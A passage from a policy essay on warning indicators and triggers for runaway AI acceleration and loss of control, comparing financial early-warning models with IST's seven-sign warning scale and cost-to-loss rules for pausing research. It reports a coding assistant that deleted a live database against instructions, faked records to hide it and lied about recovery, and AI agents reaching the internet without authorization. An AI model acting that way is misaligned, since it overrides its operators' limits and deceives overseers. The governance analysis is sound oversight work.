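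An approach from military intelligence relies even more on judgment. Cold War analysts listed in advance the signs that an attack was coming, such as a buildup of forces, and then looked for evidence of each one. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), apply this "indications and warning" method to AI systems that escape human control. They list seven signs:

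- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal
- gradual drift away from intended behavior

The seven signs are kinds of behavior, not regularly measured quantities like the indicators in a financial model. They include AI improving itself only as a possible future form of drift, so the method would give little direct warning of faster research.

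The evidence is used to assign a level from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviors appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across several deployments. The criteria for Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more of the seven signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, people have lost the means of control.

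One of the report's cases shows that the scale is hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could undo it. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors link the incident to three of the seven signs, and it involved concealment and harm. If meeting some of the Level 4 criteria is enough, this incident alone has already put the world at "severe", but if incidents must also be widespread, it belongs at Level 2. The three authors describe it as isolated and quickly contained, and take no position on the current level.

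Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused real-world harm. Whether these incidents count as "widespread" depends on how often people used the models, just as the meaning of a financial signal depends on the base rate.

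A dashboard's great advantage is that experts can respond to something nobody thought to measure. The ESRB did this in June 2026, when it rated cyber risk severe without an indicator for it. But relying on judgment can also delay action. After the ESRB warned Austria about housing, the country took more than five years to impose binding limits on mortgages.

Expert judgment about AI is also hard to verify because outsiders can't see much of the evidence, including over half of what METR found most informative at Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. Those ties may be how METR gained access, but a skeptical reader has little way to check its conclusions.

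### A threshold that officials may override

Officials could instead treat a threshold as a default that they can depart from if they explain why. Under the Basel framework, regulators calculate a suggested capital buffer, then use their judgment to set the actual one and explain their decision. Recipients of an ESRB recommendation must similarly act on it or explain why they haven't. An AI version might require a government agency to begin an audit within 14 days of an alarm or publish its reasons for not doing so.

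This would let officials correct an obvious mistake, such as the buffer formula's reading in 2009, while recording who made the decision and why, so that others could later compare the reasons with events. In finance, however, discretion has often led to inaction, which is partly why so few countries had a buffer to release in 2020. For AI, an agency might say that its reasons depended on confidential company data, which would make the explanation nearly useless to outsiders. A second body with access to the same data, such as a legislative committee, could check it.

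### Which proposals could a government use tomorrow?

A working trigger needs a number, someone with the authority to decide that it has been reached, and an action.

| Proposal | Number | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong essay | Two-month tasks, completed half the time | An independent body, not named | Halt |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | None | "Policymakers" | Several options, including a speed limit and pausing some research |
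| IST warning levels | Only at some levels, such as three signs in one case | Nobody named | Left to later publications |

Only the essay fills all three columns, and the independent body it proposes would still need legal authority. The paper by Chan, Winter and their co-authors is better understood as a list of powers that governments should consider acquiring. A government could start on the reporting requirements now, because they don't depend on a threshold.

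IST is also working on thresholds for AI that improves itself. Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks which uses of AI in research call for stronger safeguards. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

Political leaders have started to ask for limits too. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI. To turn that principle into a trigger, governments would have to agree on what counts as losing control and who decides that it has happened.

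### When is a weak alarm worth acting on?

An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a cheap response. Suppose an action costs C, and would avert a loss of L if the event occurred. The cost is certain, while the expected benefit is the probability of the event, p, multiplied by L. The action is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C/L

This is Sarlin and von Schweinitz's fixed cutoff, p > 1 − μ, with estimated costs instead of a stated preference. The loss must include only the damage that the action would prevent. A pause that merely moved the research to another country would prevent very little, however bad the event was.

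The table applies the rule to two alarms from earlier sections to show the difference that precision makes. Berg and Pattillo found that 37 percent of the signals model's alarms were right. For an indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35, only 3 percent of alarms would be right if the base rate were 1 percent. The costs and losses are invented, except for the $84 million cost of closer reporting, which is the annual budget that IFP proposes for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

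| Action | Cost | Loss averted | Cutoff | Worth taking at 3%? | Worth taking at 37%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer reporting for a year | $84 million | $30 billion | 0.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Audits of all leading companies | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Three-month pause in frontier research | $100 billion | $400 billion | 25% | No | Yes |

A government using the weaker alarm would pause about 33 times for each real event and spend $3.3 trillion to avert $400 billion of losses. With the stronger alarm, it would pause about 2.7 times and spend $270 billion.

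The rule also shows which decisions an alarm can change. If the weaker indicator caught two thirds of pre-event months, the risk in a month without a signal would be about 0.4 percent. Closer reporting would be worthwhile even at that risk, so it should be permanent. Audits would be worthwhile only after an alarm, and a pause would not be worthwhile even then. For the signals model in the Asian test, the chance of a crisis was 24 percent even without an alarm. Reporting and audits would be justified all the time there, and the alarm would affect only the decision to pause.

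No AI indicator is known to be right 37 percent of the time. At a base rate of 1 percent, an indicator that accurate would need a noise-to-signal ratio as low as about 0.017. The real exchange rate, the best of the 15 financial indicators in the table, had a ratio of 0.22 for currency crises.

The size of the loss matters as much as the quality of the alarm. If every loss in the table were ten times larger, the cutoff for a pause would fall to 2.5 percent, and even the weaker alarm would justify one. If the loss were human extinction, some people would set the cutoff so low that they would favor a pause without any alarm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that a 5 percent chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. By the cost-to-loss rule, they are right if making it a priority would avert a loss at least 20 times the cost.

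Governments can also look for actions that are useful even if the alarm is false. IFP chose 23 proposals that would bring some benefit even if automated AI research and its risks proved unlikely. It also wanted measures that would do little to slow the spread of existing AI and that governments were unlikely to misuse. Taking such measures after a false alarm would do little net harm, so their cutoffs can be low.

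### How to test the warning before relying on it

No warning system for AI acceleration has a track record yet, but a government could start building one now. The plan below is designed to prevent problems that economists found in their own models.

| Step | What to do | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the rules | Publish each indicator's definition, threshold and signal window before its first reading | Tornell adjusted his model after 1997, then seemed to predict that year's crises |
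| Archive the data | Save every figure as first reported, with the date | Later revisions make a model look better than it was at the time |
| Log every reading | Record silences as well as alarms, and what officials did after each one | People remember the alarms that came true |
| Review on fixed dates | Change thresholds only at scheduled reviews, and only for future readings | Officials could move a threshold to avoid an inconvenient alarm |

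Test makers will still have to update their tests between reviews, which can change the measured rate of progress, as METR's longer tasks did in early 2026. When this happens, the agency should calculate both the old and new versions until the next review, but apply the threshold only to the old one. If the old test can no longer measure the newest models, the agency should log the reading as missing, because logging it as "no warning" would make the indicator look more reassuring than it was.

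A warning that helps prevent a crisis can look like a false alarm, so reviewers should use the log to score alarms that led to action separately from those that did not.

Each entry should also include a probability for a precisely defined near-term event, such as METR's measured task length more than tripling within six months. With monthly entries and a six-month window, reviewers could score 18 of the 24 entries after two years. That is too few for a precise estimate, especially as neighboring months would be similar, but it could reveal an indicator that gives constant alarms or a badly overconfident forecaster.

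The plan still can't produce a hit rate for runaway acceleration. If only 3 percent of alarms were right, it would take about 33 alarms, on average, to get one correct one. Governments would have to decide whether to rely on the system long before they had seen that many.

Exercises can test the response much sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. IST ran two exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident, and found serious gaps in people's understanding of the consequences. An exercise can also show whether an agency can reach the right people at a company within a day, or whether two agencies each think the other is in charge. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the White House set clear roles for government agencies working on AI, so this confusion between agencies may be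 quite likely in the United States.

### Is there time for any of this?

A serious objection is that a fast acceleration would be over before a board could review the evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI systems act faster than people can respond, so at the highest levels of danger there may be too little time to contain a problem after detecting it. They add that by Level 4, the systems involved may already be in use at scale.

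A model by Chan, Winter and colleagues gives an idea of the speed. It starts once AI can do all AI research. Better software then adds to the automated workforce, which improves the software further. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. On these figures, a board that met every three months would see the following:

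| Months after full automation | Pace of progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 9 | About 2 times |
| 12 | Almost 3 times |
| 15 | About 5 times |
| 18 | More than 10 times |

The model leaves out limits on computing power and data. It also depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. The paper's central estimates suggest it would, but in two of the three research fields behind them, the margin of error includes the opposite result, in which progress gradually slows.

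Even on these assumptions, a board that met quarterly would have about three meetings before the pace doubled. The greater danger is that it would spend those meetings arguing about whether the acceleration was real, and then have only a few months left. Chan, Winter and their co-authors therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They suggest making emergency plans and agreeing on procedures with data center operators for pausing particular AI research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the think tank RAND that also includes "break-glass plans" for crises.

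Companies have shown they can stop quickly when they want to. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an incident in which about 1,200 of its AI agents reached the internet without authorization. A government would find it harder to pause several competing companies, especially if some were abroad. It might also abuse the power to pause them, for example by slowing every company except one it favored. Fixed rules that apply to all leading companies would reduce that risk.

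Some people think it is already too late to wait for an alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Under the cost-to-loss rule, anyone who already puts the risk above the cutoff for a pause should support one now, whatever the indicators show.

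For everyone else, a short automatic pause could give officials time to review the evidence. Suppose a two-week halt to the most heavily automated research cost $2 billion and averted $40 billion of losses by letting officials prevent some of the harm. The cutoff would be 5 percent, so the 3 percent alarm would still not justify the halt. But two independent indicators that predicted as well as the real exchange rate and stock prices did for banking crises would raise a 1 percent base rate to about 6 percent, just above the cutoff. The halt would end after two weeks unless a named official extended it and published the reasons.
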